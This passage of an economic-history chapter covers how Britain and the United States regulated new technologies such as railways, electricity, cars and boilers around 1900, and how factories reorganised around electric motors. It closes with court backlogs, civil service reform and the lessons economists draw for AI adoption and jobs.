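The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned adulterated or falsely labelled food and drugs from interstate trade. Labels on medicines had to disclose alcohol, opium, cocaine and certain other drugs. A first offence carried a fine of up to $200, which fits Glaeser and Shleifer's account of small, regular penalties. Chemists at the Department of Agriculture tested the products, but the government had to prove each case in court. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the act covered false statements about ingredients but not false promises of a cure. Congress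 amended the act the next year to cover such promises, but only if the seller intended to deceive. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed about a hundred people, Congress began requiring manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

The evidence that regulation helped is better for meat. State laws on livestock disease had conflicted with one another, and no farmer could stop an infected herd from arriving by train. In 1884 Congress set up the Bureau of Animal Industry, which fought these diseases by restricting the movement of animals and destroying infected herds. Law cites Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode, who estimate that eradicating one cattle disease, Texas fever, brought benefits worth 9 to 20 times the cost.

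### Cars

Britain's first cars came under the Locomotive Act of 1865, which Parliament had written for heavy steam engines on roads. The Act limited vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament dropped the flag in 1878 and exempted light vehicles from the old rules in 1896. The Motor Car Act of 1903 required number plates and driving licences and raised the speed limit to 20 miles an hour. Anyone old enough could get a licence for five shillings without taking a test, and Britain did not make tests compulsory until 1935.

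American states moved at about the same pace. Connecticut limited cars to 12 miles an hour in cities and 15 elsewhere in 1901, and Massachusetts began to license drivers in 1903. These laws regulated drivers, and for decades hardly any laws regulated the design of cars. Congress did not create federal safety standards for new cars until 1966.

In the meantime, courts did some of the regulating. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), a wheel with defective wooden spokes had collapsed and injured the driver. He had bought the car from a dealer, so under the usual rule he could not have sued the manufacturer, with whom he had no contract. New York's highest court let him recover anyway, because Buick should have inspected the wheel. Benjamin Cardozo wrote the opinion. His father, Albert, is one of Glaeser and Shleifer's examples of a corrupt New York judge. The case fits poorly with a simple version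 of their argument, since an injured man beat a large company under negligence liability in the same state only two generations later.

### Private standards and the boiler code

Steam boilers were an old technology by 1900, but they still exploded. Insurers paid for the damage, so they had a strong reason to prevent explosions. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured and could refuse to cover unsafe ones. Fire insurers later took a similar approach to electrical equipment. They paid for the testing laboratory that opened in 1894 and became Underwriters Laboratories, and in 1897 they helped write a national wiring code.

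Not every boiler owner had insurance. In March 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state passed a law in 1907 and set detailed rules for building boilers. Ohio then adopted its own rules. Manufacturers now might have to build a different design for every state, so the American Society of Mechanical Engineers appointed a committee in 1911 to write one code for the whole country. The society published the code in 1915.

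The society could not force anyone to follow the code. States and cities gave it legal force by adopting it, which saved them from finding their own experts. Engineers could revise the code as steel and welding improved, while inspectors checked specific details such as plate thickness.

This arrangement gave private experts considerable power over competitors. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable after volunteers on its boiler committee used an official interpretation of the code to discourage sales of a rival's safety device. One of the volunteers worked for the company that dominated the market.

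### How long did the first responses take?

Of the eight technologies in the table below, two date from before 1870, four date from 1870 to 1914, and two entered commercial use in or after 1914. All were sold to the public as a product or service, could harm people other than their owners, and eventually came under a public authority in both countries. The table omits food because adulteration has no date of first use.

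A "first law" is the first general statute on the safety, price or licensing of the technology, excluding acts that authorised a single company. A "body with power" is a public authority that could license, forbid or give binding orders. The American dates are federal except for electricity and cars, which states regulated first. Each date refers to the named service, company, court ruling or statute. The 1907 date for Wisconsin is in Troesken and in Lyon and Wilson. The dates for the Aeronautics Branch and the Federal Radio Commission come from a list in Novak (2020), in *Institutional Economics and the Progressive Movement*.

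| Technology and country | First commercial use | First law | First body with power | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, Britain | 1812, *Comet* on the Clyde | 1846, Steam Navigation Act | 1851, Board of Trade, Steam Navigation Act | 39 |
| Steamboats, US | 1807, Fulton's Hudson service | 1838, Steamboat Act | 1852, federal inspectors, Steamboat Act | 45 |
| Railways, Britain | 1825, Stockton and Darlington | 1840, Railway Regulation Act | 1842, Board of Trade, Railway Regulation Act | 17 |
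| Railways, US | 1830, Baltimore and Ohio | 1887, Interstate Commerce Act | 1906, Interstate Commerce Commission, Hepburn Act | 76 |
| Electricity, Britain | 1882, Holborn Viaduct station | 1882, Electric Lighting Act | 1882, Board of Trade, same act | 0 |
| Electricity, US | 1882, Pearl Street station | 1887, Massachusetts | 1907, Wisconsin commission | 25 |
| Telephone, Britain | 1879, London exchange | 1869, Telegraph Act, which a court applied in 1880 | 1880, Post Office, same ruling | 1 |
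| Telephone, US | 1878, New Haven exchange | 1910, Mann–Elkins Act | 1910, Interstate Commerce Commission, same act | 32 |
| Cars, Britain | 1896, Daimler company | 1896, Locomotives on Highways Act | 1903, local councils, Motor Car Act | 7 |
| Cars, US | 1896, Duryea company | 1901, Connecticut speed law | 1903, Massachusetts licensing law | 7 |
| Radio, Britain | 1900, Marconi's ship service | 1904, Wireless Telegraphy Act | 1904, Post Office, same act | 4 |
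| Radio, US | About 1900, Marconi's ship service | 1910, Wireless Ship Act | 1927, Federal Radio Commission | 27 |
| Air travel, Britain | 1919, London–Paris service | 1911, Aerial Navigation Act | 1919, Air Ministry, Air Navigation Act | 0 |
| Air travel, US | 1914, St Petersburg–Tampa service | 1926, Air Commerce Act | 1926, Aeronautics Branch | 12 |
| Nuclear power, Britain | 1956, Calder Hall | 1946, Atomic Energy Act | 1959, licensing under the Nuclear Installations Act | 3 |
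| Nuclear power, US | 1957, Shippingport | 1946, Atomic Energy Act | 1954, Atomic Energy Commission, Atomic Energy Act | −3 |

The median lag is three and a half years in Britain and 26 in the United States. Britain often already had a department that could take on the work. In 1880, for example, a court ruled that the telephone was a kind of telegraph, which brought it under the Post Office's existing monopoly. American reformers had to win over many states or persuade Congress to create a new body.

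These figures depend heavily on the definitions. In 1842 British railway inspectors could stop an unsafe line from opening but could not set fares, while the American date refers to power over rates. The table excludes Massachusetts's earlier railway commission because it could only give advice, but railway managers generally took that advice because defiance might have led to a harsher law. Some bodies with formal powers hardly used them. The table also leaves out technologies that never got a regulator, so it makes governments look more responsive than they were. Eight cases are too few to show whether lags grew when several technologies arrived together.

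### Did the railways want regulation?

The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in the 1960s that American business had shaped the new regulation for its own benefit. In his account, railway managers had tried to keep rates up by agreement, but some companies always broke the agreements and started price wars, so the managers wanted the federal government to enforce the agreements. Some railway leaders did favour a commission. The Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era* quotes Chauncey Depew, the New York Central's lawyer, as saying he had become convinced that commissions were necessary to protect both the public and the railways.

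But the act of 1887 banned pooling, the sort of agreement that Kolko thought the railways wanted to enforce. Thomas Gilligan, William Marshall and Barry Weingast offer a better explanation, which Law summarises. Railways competed for long journeys between large cities but often had a monopoly over short ones. Under the new rule, a railway that charged $6 for a long journey and $10 for a shorter one on the same line would have to lower the $10 rate, raise the $6 rate or do some of both. Farmers on the short routes hoped for cheaper transport, while railways hoped for an excuse to raise their long-distance rates. The bill needed majorities in both the House and the Senate, and it offered something to both farmers and railways.

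Kolko's argument fits 1906 less well. Railway companies and their Senate allies fought the Hepburn bill hard, according to the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library's *Railroad Regulation*. In the following decade the commission refused many of the rate increases railways requested, even as their costs rose, so if any group had captured it by then, it was the shippers. Some historians blame the commission for driving railway companies into insolvency.

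New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* reports William Novak's view that the founders of the commissions worried about corporate influence long before economists used the term "capture". The ban on commissioners owning railway shares is some evidence for this, although a commissioner could still hope for a railway job later.

### Did regulation make electricity cheaper?

In 1962 the economists George Stigler and Claire Friedland asked whether regulation had achieved what its supporters promised. They compared electricity prices in the early 1920s between American states that had regulated electricity before 1920 and the roughly one-third that had not. After allowing for differences in income, city population, fuel prices and the use of water power, they found that prices were less than 5 per cent lower in the regulated states, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.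 Many economists took this as proof that the regulatory commissions had done almost nothing.

The estimate was wrong. Sam Peltzman, in an essay for Chicago Booth Review (1993), explains that Stigler and Friedland had entered regulated states in their data as 10 instead of 1, which made the effect look ten times too small. They had also used the wrong kind of logarithm, which shrank it further by a factor of about 2.3. After both corrections, regulation was associated with prices about 25% lower and output more than 50% higher. The corrected effect was still not statistically significant, so the data are consistent with a large benefit but do not establish one.

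Another problem with the comparison, as Gregg Jarrell pointed out in 1978, was that states without a commission usually still had cities that regulated electricity. He found that states with low prices were the first to set up commissions, and that their prices then fell more slowly than elsewhere. He concluded that the companies had wanted state commissions to protect them from tougher city councils, much as Troesken thinks Chicago's gas companies did.

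Higher prices could have served a legitimate purpose by encouraging investment. A power company could not move its generators and wires to another town, so once it had built them, a corrupt council could demand bribes or force prices below cost. Companies that expected this would build too little. John Neufeld found in *Corruption, Quasi-Rents, and the Regulation of Electric Utilities* (2008) that the timing of state regulation was more consistent with protecting such investments than with a simple contest for monopoly profits.

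Lyon and Wilson used the growth of generating capacity to test whether state commissions gave investors more security or helped companies act as monopolies. If commissions gave investors more security, companies should have added generators faster. If commissions helped companies act as monopolies, the companies should have sold less electricity at higher prices and needed fewer generators. Using census data for every fifth year from 1902 to 1937, they compared each state before and after it adopted regulation, allowing for city growth and existing capacity. Private companies in states without a commission increased their capacity by about 120 per cent every five years on average. In one of the main models, state regulation reduced this growth by 46 percentage points. The effect was largest in fast-growing states.

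That result favours capture, but not decisively. It was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and it almost vanished without controls for fixed differences between states. States also chose when to adopt regulation, and may have done so because they expected growth to slow. A commission that stopped rival companies from building plants side by side would also have reduced investment, without hurting anyone.

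Glaeser and Shleifer respond to the capture theory by arguing that people around 1900 had far more reason to worry about corrupt judges than about commissioners who later took jobs in industry. Law's point that a rule can benefit a company and the public at the same time is more useful. Large meatpackers gained from federal inspection partly because small competitors found it harder to afford, but customers also got safer meat. Knowing who lobbied for a law is therefore not enough to tell whether it worked.

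Troesken argues that corruption grows under each arrangement for utilities until voters will no longer tolerate it, and that a change then helps for a while even if the new system is no better designed. City councils sold favours under the franchise system, and companies later befriended state commissioners. In Glaeser and Shleifer's terms, X would fall as companies learned how to influence a commission, so a reform that worked in 1907 might have stopped working by the 1930s.

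## How did firms reorganise around the new technologies?

By 1920 manufacturers in most American cities could buy electricity from a regulated company, but many had not yet worked out how best to use it. Owners could usually change how they organised work without waiting for a legislature or a court, but they still took about forty years to reorganise their factories around electric motors.

### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

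In a machine shop of the 1880s, a steam engine turned a metal shaft, about three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the building. Leather belts connected this line shaft to shorter shafts, and more belts connected those to the lathes and drills below.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains how this system limited the shop. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft, whatever order the work followed, and they all stopped if the engine broke down. All the shafting turned all day, even if only one lathe was in use, and turning it took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

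The first owners to buy electric motors changed very little. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. Electricity let the owners use power from a dam upriver, but the weaving rooms worked as before.

Some owners then gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, an arrangement called group drive. By 1892 General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning a total of about a mile of shafting. Managers could shut down one department while the others kept running, put related operations together, and build factories in new shapes. The Keating Wheel Company's 1897 factory had six wings at right angles to the main building, which would have been very awkward to power with belts from a central shaft.

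With unit drive, each machine had its own motor and the overhead shafts disappeared. Owners could arrange the machines in the order the work followed. Cranes could travel overhead, roofs could be lighter, and electric lamps or skylights could go where the belts had been. The U.S. Government Printing Office added forty presses without enlarging its building.

Electric drive benefited factories more by raising output than by saving fuel. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, but fuel was only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so the saving was less than 1 per cent of the total. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that factories often produced 20 to 30 per cent more with the same floor space, machines and workers. He was summarising what manufacturers had told technical societies, and those with disappointing results had less reason to report them.

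Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, used a better method and found a smaller gain. He used state records from 1905 to 1926 on 714 North Carolina cotton mills to compare changes at mills that electrified with changes at mills that did not. Electrification raised output per worker by 10 per cent and total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour, machinery and power combined, by 9 per cent.

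Since the two figures are so close, extra machinery and power explain little of the gain. Damron concludes that better layouts explain most of it, though he could not observe the layouts directly. Mills that ran entirely on electricity did produce more per worker than those that combined it with steam or water, but they may also have had newer buildings or better managers.

### Why owners kept their old plant

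In 1990 Paul David argued that factories electrified slowly because their old equipment still worked. Keeping that equipment could be a sensible choice.

| Cost per unit of output | Steam plant | Electric plant |
|---|---|---|
| Running costs | $90 | $75 |
| Cost of building the plant | $20 | $25 |
| Total | $110 | $100 |

If an electric plant costs $100 to build and run and a steam plant costs $110, someone building a new factory would choose electricity. But an owner who already has a steam plant can't recover what it cost to build, so he compares his running costs of $90 with the full $100 for an electric plant. He keeps the steam engine until it wears out or electricity becomes much cheaper.

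Damron's evidence broadly fits this account. Mills that relied on dams and water wheels were slower to switch to electricity than steam-powered mills. Location and capital also mattered. In other industries, factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric station were more likely to electrify than distant ones. Factories owned by corporations were also more likely to electrify, mainly because they had more capital.

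Devine reports that unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor, often took five to seven times the motor capacity of group drive. If ten lathes each need five horsepower at their busiest but average only one, a group motor of perhaps ten horsepower can drive them all, because they are rarely all busy at once. With unit drive, each lathe needs its own five-horsepower motor, for a total of fifty horsepower.

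Owners also needed advice on how to use the motors. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and to do the engineering work for free. Sarah Sheridan, who ran its sales department, used engineers to sell a complete service rather than just electricity.

The gains appeared across American industry in the 1920s. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, calculate that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

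Rising wages, as well as electricity, led firms to reorganise. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the hourly wage in industry was 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to save labour and keep reliable workers. David and Wright think high wages and electrification reinforced each other, which makes it hard to say how much each contributed.

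Devine thinks factories first used electric motors in 1883, and unit drive became the most common arrangement only in the 1920s. That delay was longer than the 26-year median for American governments to regulate the eight technologies compared earlier. Factory owners were slow even though they stood to profit from changing and needed nobody's vote, so a long delay in government doesn't by itself show that politicians were unusually slow or that powerful interests blocked them.

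### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that official statistics understate productivity growth while firms reorganise and overstate it afterwards. This happens because statisticians count a new motor as investment but miss much of the work of redesigning the factory around it.

Suppose a factory has 100 workers who each produce $1,000 of goods a year. One year the owner takes ten of them off production to plan a new layout and train the others. Measured output falls from $100,000 to $90,000, a 10 per cent drop in output per worker. But the ten workers have improved how the factory is organised. If that improvement is worth the $10,000 of goods they would otherwise have made, true output has not fallen.

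The next year all 100 return to production, and the new layout raises output to $104,000. Measured output per worker rises by almost 16 per cent, although true output has risen by only 4 per cent. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

For a whole economy, the amount by which official figures understate productivity growth is:

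missed growth = (m − 1) × s × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock)

Here s is measured investment as a share of output, and m is the full value of each dollar of new equipment once firms have reorganised around it. If every dollar spent on motors comes with two dollars' worth of redesign and training, m is 3. Let s be 5 per cent. Early on, investment might grow by 20 per cent a year and the capital stock by 5 per cent. Official figures would be too low by 2 × 0.05 × 0.15, or 1.5 percentage points a year. Later, if investment grows by 2 per cent and the capital stock by 8 per cent, the figures would be too high by 0.6 points. Once investment and the capital stock grow at the same rate, the error disappears, even if firms are still reorganising.

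Measuring m is difficult. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimate it from share prices, assuming that investors will pay for a well-organised firm even if its accounts omit that value. But investors also pay more for a firm that has a monopoly or that they are too optimistic about, which would inflate the estimate of m. In a later version of the study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than official figures showed, mostly because of software.

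The history of electrification only partly fits the J-curve. In figures that Devine reproduces, output per unit of capital in American manufacturing fell by about half between 1879 and 1919, then rose by about half in the 1920s. But it had already fallen by 30 per cent by 1899, when electric motors drove less than 5 per cent of factory machinery, so something else must have caused most of the early decline.

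### Managers and mergers

In *The Visible Hand* (1977), the business historian Alfred Chandler argued that fast machines and cheap transport created a new kind of firm, run by salaried managers instead of its owners. American railways were the first to adopt this structure, in the 1850s, because trains on a single track could collide unless someone coordinated them over hundreds of miles. Manufacturers followed in the 1880s. A skilled worker could roll about 3,000 cigarettes a day, while James Bonsack's machine could make more than 100,000. A firm that bought several of these machines needed a steady supply of tobacco and a national sales force, so it hired managers to organise both.

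Chandler thought large firms succeeded mainly because they were efficient. His account fits cigarettes, steel and meatpacking, but many makers of furniture, jewellery and machine tools stayed small and did well by making varied goods to order. It also explains less about firms that grew by buying their competitors.

In *The Great Merger Movement in American Business* (1985), Naomi Lamoreaux was able to trace the market shares of 93 companies formed in the American merger wave of 1895 to 1904. Seventy-two of them controlled at least 40 per cent of their industry, and 42 at least 70 per cent.

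Lamoreaux's explanation of the mergers begins with expensive new plants. Suppose a mill makes paper at $100 a ton, of which $60 is interest and other costs that continue when the mill is idle. The owner loses less by running than by closing as long as the price stays above $40. In several industries, many firms had built such plants shortly before the depression of 1893. When demand fell, they all kept producing and prices collapsed. Agreements to keep prices up soon broke down, so the firms merged.

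*Inventing Modern Invention* (Hartog, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues, 2024) instead says that the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 set off the mergers. The two explanations are compatible, since the act made price agreements riskier but left it unclear for years whether mergers were illegal. But most of the mergers came between 1898 and 1902, which fits the depression as a cause better than the act alone.

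Many of the new companies later lost market share. United States Steel made about two-thirds of American steel when it was founded in 1901 but less than half by the early 1920s. If the mergers had mainly made production cheaper, the new companies should have kept more of their markets.

### Research laboratories

Size gave firms a reason to pay for research. Saving a cent per unit is worth $10,000 to a firm that makes a million units a year, but $1 million to one that makes a hundred million.

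German dye companies such as BASF and Hoechst had research laboratories by the 1870s and 1880s, while American firms mostly bought patents from independent inventors. In 1885 the head of American Bell's patent department told his managers that employing professional inventors would never pay. American Bell's successor, AT&T, later owned Bell Labs, perhaps the most successful industrial laboratory of the twentieth century.

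General Electric opened a research laboratory in 1900, but few American firms copied it until the First World War cut off German dyes and chemicals. To find out what changed, Hartog and his co-authors digitised half a million pages of patent yearbooks covering about 1.6 million American patents. They linked the inventors to census records and the firms to surveys of industrial laboratories.

Until the early 1920s, most inventors were craftsmen, and those who worked together were often relatives. Engineers and teams of colleagues then quickly became more important. Engineers were 0.7 per cent of the population but produced a quarter of patents by 1945, according to the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna. Almost all the growth in teamwork between 1920 and 1945 came from firms and their laboratories.

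Laboratories also produced a disproportionate share of patents that combined technologies in radically new ways. Hartog and his co-authors argue that each new technology adds possible combinations but makes it harder for one person to know enough to find the good ones. A laboratory could put a chemist and an electrical engineer in the same building. Laboratories may simply have hired the best inventors, however, so the comparison can't show how much the laboratories themselves contributed. A drawback of the new system was that women and immigrants had a much smaller part in it than in the old one.

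### Did needing several technologies slow firms down?

Factory owners had to wait for several other inventions to spread before they could get all the benefits of unit drive. Westinghouse began to sell a practical alternating-current motor in 1892, but toolmakers were still designing most machines for belts in 1904. Utilities overtook factories' own generators only around 1914, and steam turbines, which made utilities' power much cheaper, became dominant around 1917.

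Progress in one technology often made another more useful. Around 1900 Frederick Taylor and Maunsel White developed a steel for cutting tools that stayed hard even when red hot, so a lathe could cut several times faster. Many older lathes were too weak to take advantage of it, so toolmakers designed stronger ones, and Devine notes that these often had a place to attach an electric motor. Tall office buildings depended on both steel frames and electric lifts. In 1908 John Carty, AT&T's chief engineer, argued that they also depended on telephones, because without them the lifts needed for messengers would leave little room for offices. His argument was reasonable, though AT&T had a commercial interest in it.

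The gains seem to have come later, and been larger, because firms needed several technologies together. David and Wright similarly describe the 1920s as a time when firms combined electric power with assembly lines, mechanical handling of materials and continuous chemical processes. This evidence comes mostly from case histories and industry averages, and it does not show what would have happened if the technologies had arrived further apart.

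Firms probably found it easier than governments to deal with technologies that affected one another. A factory owner could ignore a technology until it was useful, and toolmakers did much of the work of fitting steel and motors together. When trams interfered with telephones, a city council had to deal with the problem whether or not it was ready.

Firms could still take on too much at once. Chandler's *Strategy and Structure* (1962) describes how DuPont, an explosives maker, expanded into paints, dyes and plastics around the First World War. One sales department and one manufacturing department handled every product, and senior managers struggled to keep up with such different businesses. A committee proposed separate divisions in 1920, but the company's president, Irénée du Pont, resisted until heavy losses in 1921 forced a change. Each product line then got its own managers. This is one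 of the clearer cases in which entering several businesses at once overloaded shared managers and separate divisions relieved them, though a recession also contributed to the losses.

### Wages, stopwatches and strikes

Workers shared unevenly in the gains from electrification. In the cotton mills Damron studied, it raised the pay of the best-paid men by about 4.5 per cent and of the best-paid women by about 3.5 per cent, but did not raise the pay of the lowest-paid. One likely reason is that better layouts reduced the need for unskilled workers to carry materials. In other industries, electrified factories paid higher wages on average but gave workers a smaller share of the value of output. The difference in share was not statistically significant when Damron followed the same factories over time.

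In *More Power to the People* (2021), Jakob Molinder, Tobias Karlsson and Kerstin Enflo examined whether electrification also led to strikes by comparing about 2,500 Swedish parishes between 1900 and 1920, as the electricity grid spread. Parishes with restless workers might have electrified first for other reasons, so the researchers also used distance from large hydroelectric plants to predict which parishes would get power.

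Strikes became more common in Sweden after electrification. Most of the additional strikes were in growing industries, where workers were demanding better terms rather than resisting cuts. Workers who had lost their jobs to machines were not the main strikers. Molinder and his co-authors conclude that electricity gave workers in the growing industries more bargaining power. The result may depend on Sweden's strong unions, and a nearby power plant could have affected strikes in other ways, for example by attracting construction workers.

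American workers often objected more to new management methods than to new machines. Taylor, who had helped develop the new tool steel, also promoted "scientific management", in which managers would time each task with a stopwatch, work out the quickest method and pay workers more for following it. His best-known example was a labourer at Bethlehem Steel who loaded 47.5 tons of iron a day instead of 12.5, for about 60 per cent more pay. Historians have since found that Taylor embellished the story, and few firms adopted his whole system.

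In August 1911, moulders at the army's Watertown Arsenal in Massachusetts walked out after an engineer timed one of them at work. Congress held hearings and in 1915 barred the army from spending money on stopwatch studies. In the 1920s, southern textile workers complained of the "stretch-out", in which managers made each worker tend more machines. It was one of the grievances behind the 1929 strike at the Loray Mill in Gastonia, North Carolina. Damron found that electrified mills had more spindles per worker, but he cannot tell from his data whether this made the work harder or only reduced the time spent moving materials.

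### How researchers apply this history to AI

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tested whether AI could already be causing a J-curve in 2017. American economic growth had slowed by 0.55 percentage points a year compared with 2000–07, equivalent to about $107 billion of output. Companies were investing between $26 billion and $39 billion in AI. AI could explain the whole slowdown only if each dollar invested in it came with $2.70 to $4.10 of unmeasured reorganisation. They thought this was possible for 2017 but not for earlier years, when AI investment was much smaller. In a later version of their paper, they described the effect of AI as small but growing.

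In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) use electrification and computing to argue that job losses appear before new jobs do. Existing firms can use a new technology to cut labour on work they already do, while new firms need time to develop products and find customers. By 1998, American firms that had started in 1978 or later employed 42 per cent of workers on payrolls, while employment at older firms had fallen by 5.7 million. These figures cover only the computing era, and for electrification Esposito and Zhang rely on the same history of redesigned factories that Devine and David tell.

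In Esposito and Zhang's model, AI's effect on paid hours depends heavily on the speed of adoption. A sudden improvement in AI cuts hours by 4.6 per cent at once. If the same improvement spreads over seven years, hours fall by only about a quarter of 1 per cent and recover after roughly seven years. Data on American jobs up to early 2026 show no difference between industries more and less exposed to language models. The model predicts this result for gradual adoption, but Esposito and Zhang point out that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on jobs.

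The patent researchers suggest that AI could make it easier to coordinate inventors, as industrial laboratories did, according to Labcompare's *Study*, a trade report on their work. They have not tested this. If they are right, AI could help firms with the reorganisation itself, which electric motors could not do. Firms adopting AI also rarely have to replace their buildings, so old plant may delay them less than it delayed mill owners, although staff still have to learn new ways of working.

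## How did governments build the capacity to respond?

The justices of the United States Supreme Court had almost no power to refuse an appeal that met the legal requirements, so they could not put off cases the way a mill owner could put off buying electric motors until his steam engine wore out. By the late 1880s they were more than three years behind.

A government's *capacity* is the staff, money, information and procedures it needs to carry out its decisions. Each new law on railways or factory hours gave judges, inspectors and clerks more to do, and most governments were still working out how to recruit, pay and inform them.

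### The Supreme Court's backlog

The US Supreme Court had 310 cases waiting at the start of its 1860 term, 636 in 1870 and 1,212 in 1880, according to *Debates on the Federal Judiciary* (Holt 2013), a collection of documents from the period. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, gives fuller figures for later years.

| Term beginning in October | New cases | Cases disposed of | Cases left over |
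|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 417 | 369 | 843 |
| 1885 | 493 | 444 | 904 |
| 1890 | 636 | 617 | 1,199 |
| 1891 | 383 | 503 | 1,079 |
| 1892 | 290 | 430 | 941 |
| 1897 | 302 | 373 | 316 |
| 1911 | 532 | 502 | 680 |
| 1927 | 754 | 859 | 190 |

Over the ten terms from 1880 to 1889, about 4,700 new cases arrived and the justices disposed of about 4,300, so r in the waiting-line model described earlier was about 1.1. Kingman's formula works only when r is below 1. Above that, the line keeps growing and never settles to an average length. A shortfall of about one case in ten was enough to produce a wait of years. New cases rose fairly steadily, so the backlog came from too much work every year rather than a sudden burst.

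Delay hurt some litigants more than others. Senator Joseph Dolph of Oregon complained in 1890 that some litigants took their opponents into federal court to delay the case. A company that owed money could wait three years more easily than an injured passenger could.

William Strong, a retired justice, blamed the courts' workload on the growth of business, the railways and "the multitude of startling inventions". Inventions did bring some of the work. Beauchamp's *The First Patent Litigation Explosion* reports that patent owners went to court over the telegraph, the telephone, electric light and almost every other prominent new technology of the century. When the Supreme Court upheld Bell's telephone patents by four votes to three in 1888, the case filled a volume of its official reports.

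But the number of patent suits did not follow the backlog closely. Beauchamp counted 469 patent suits in the federal trial courts of New York City and Philadelphia in 1880, and between 200 and 250 in 1890, when the Supreme Court was further behind than ever. Appeals came years after trials, which could explain part of the mismatch. Many of the suits also concerned simple inventions. In 1883 patent owners filed about a thousand suits in northern New York, mostly over a way of making a well by driving a pipe into the ground.

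Congress itself had added to the federal courts' work. After the Civil War, it let people bring civil rights claims in federal courts and let state prisoners challenge their detention there. An 1875 act opened the federal trial courts to a wide range of disputes under federal law and made it easier to move cases out of state courts. The Federal Judicial Center's *The Federal Judiciary During the Gilded Age* (2026) lists that act among the causes of significant growth in federal caseloads. Critics at the time thought that excluding suits between citizens of different states from federal court would cut the caseload by as much as a third.

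The backlog had already doubled in the 1860s, before the telephone or the electric lamp. Railways, population growth and Congress's laws therefore seem to have contributed more than the newer inventions, but their exact shares cannot be calculated because the yearly counts do not separate cases by subject.

### Why relief took fifteen years

Representative George McCrary proposed regional appeals courts in 1876. Nearly everyone in Congress agreed that the justices needed help, but disagreed about what kind. Many southern and western Democrats thought federal courts favoured eastern corporations and wanted to send cases back to the states. Republicans and corporate lawyers wanted more federal judges. The Senate passed a bill for appeals courts in 1882, but the House Judiciary Committee never brought it to a vote.

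Congress narrowed the federal courts' jurisdiction in 1887, but this did little to slow the flow of appeals. Once Republicans controlled both houses, Senator William Evarts of New York found a compromise that kept most of the existing courts, and it became law in March 1891. The Evarts Act created nine regional courts of appeals and added one judge to each region. Their decisions were normally final in patent cases, tax cases, most criminal cases and suits between citizens of different states, although the Supreme Court could choose to review any of them.

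New cases at the Supreme Court fell by more than half in two years, from 623 in 1890 to 275 in 1892, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Landmark Legislation*. The justices cleared their backlog without working faster, because other judges took over much of their work, including most patent disputes about new technology.

The relief lasted about fifteen years. The Supreme Court Historical Society's *The Fuller Court, 1888-1910* links the next backlog to lawsuits against new laws on business and working conditions, so laws meant to solve one problem created more work for the judges. In 1925 Congress let the justices choose most of their cases, and the backlog soon fell below two hundred.

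The overload was real, and it occurred at a shared bottleneck. But the remedy was available for fifteen years before it passed, delayed by a dispute over which courts would treat corporations more favorably.

### Hiring by examination

In 1881 Charles Guiteau, who believed the Republican Party owed him a government post, shot President James Garfield. Public anger helped reformers pass the Pendleton Act of 1883, which replaced political appointment with examinations for some federal jobs and protected those employees from dismissal for refusing to give money to a party.

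The Post Office employed about a third of federal workers. The act at first covered only post offices with more than fifty employees, in 23 cities, and presidents later extended it to nearly 600 cities. In *Strengthening State Capacity*, Aneja and Xu (2023) compared delivery errors in reformed and unreformed cities before and after each change, controlling for office size because it determined which cities were reformed first. They found that errors fell by 15 to 20 per cent after reform.

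Examinations do not seem to have brought in better clerks. The new staff had much the same backgrounds as the old, and the offices did not gain workers or handle less mail. The improvement was largest in election years, when unreformed offices lost many experienced people. The main benefit, according to the American Economic Association's *Building better bureaucracy* (2024), was that clerks no longer lost their jobs whenever the presidency changed hands.

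The reform achieved less in the customs service, which collected more than half of federal revenue. Moreira and Pérez (2024), in *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance*, found that employees hired by examination had better professional backgrounds and stayed longer, but that the cost of collecting each dollar did not fall significantly. Managers got around the rules by hiring more people into posts that did not require an examination, and politicians still chose the heads of the customs districts. The two studies do not really conflict, because the customs comparison included only eleven districts and could have missed an improvement as large as the Post Office's.

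Both studies suggest that a government could get more from its existing staff by keeping them in their jobs, which cost very little. Neither study is about regulating machines.

### Paying for a larger state

In 1890 the United States government got most of its revenue from import duties and taxes on alcohol and tobacco. Congress passed a 2 per cent tax on incomes above $4,000 in 1894, but the Supreme Court struck it down the next year by five votes to four. A constitutional amendment finally allowed an income tax in 1913. The new tax started at 1 per cent on incomes above $3,000 and rose to 7 per cent for the very rich.

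Other countries adopted income taxes sooner. Japan did so in 1887, and Prussia introduced a graduated tax in 1891, with a top rate of 4 per cent. Britain already had an income tax, and in 1909 the chancellor, David Lloyd George, proposed higher taxes on large incomes and on land to pay for old-age pensions and battleships. The House of Lords rejected his budget, which caused a constitutional crisis and two general elections before the Lords lost their power to block money bills.

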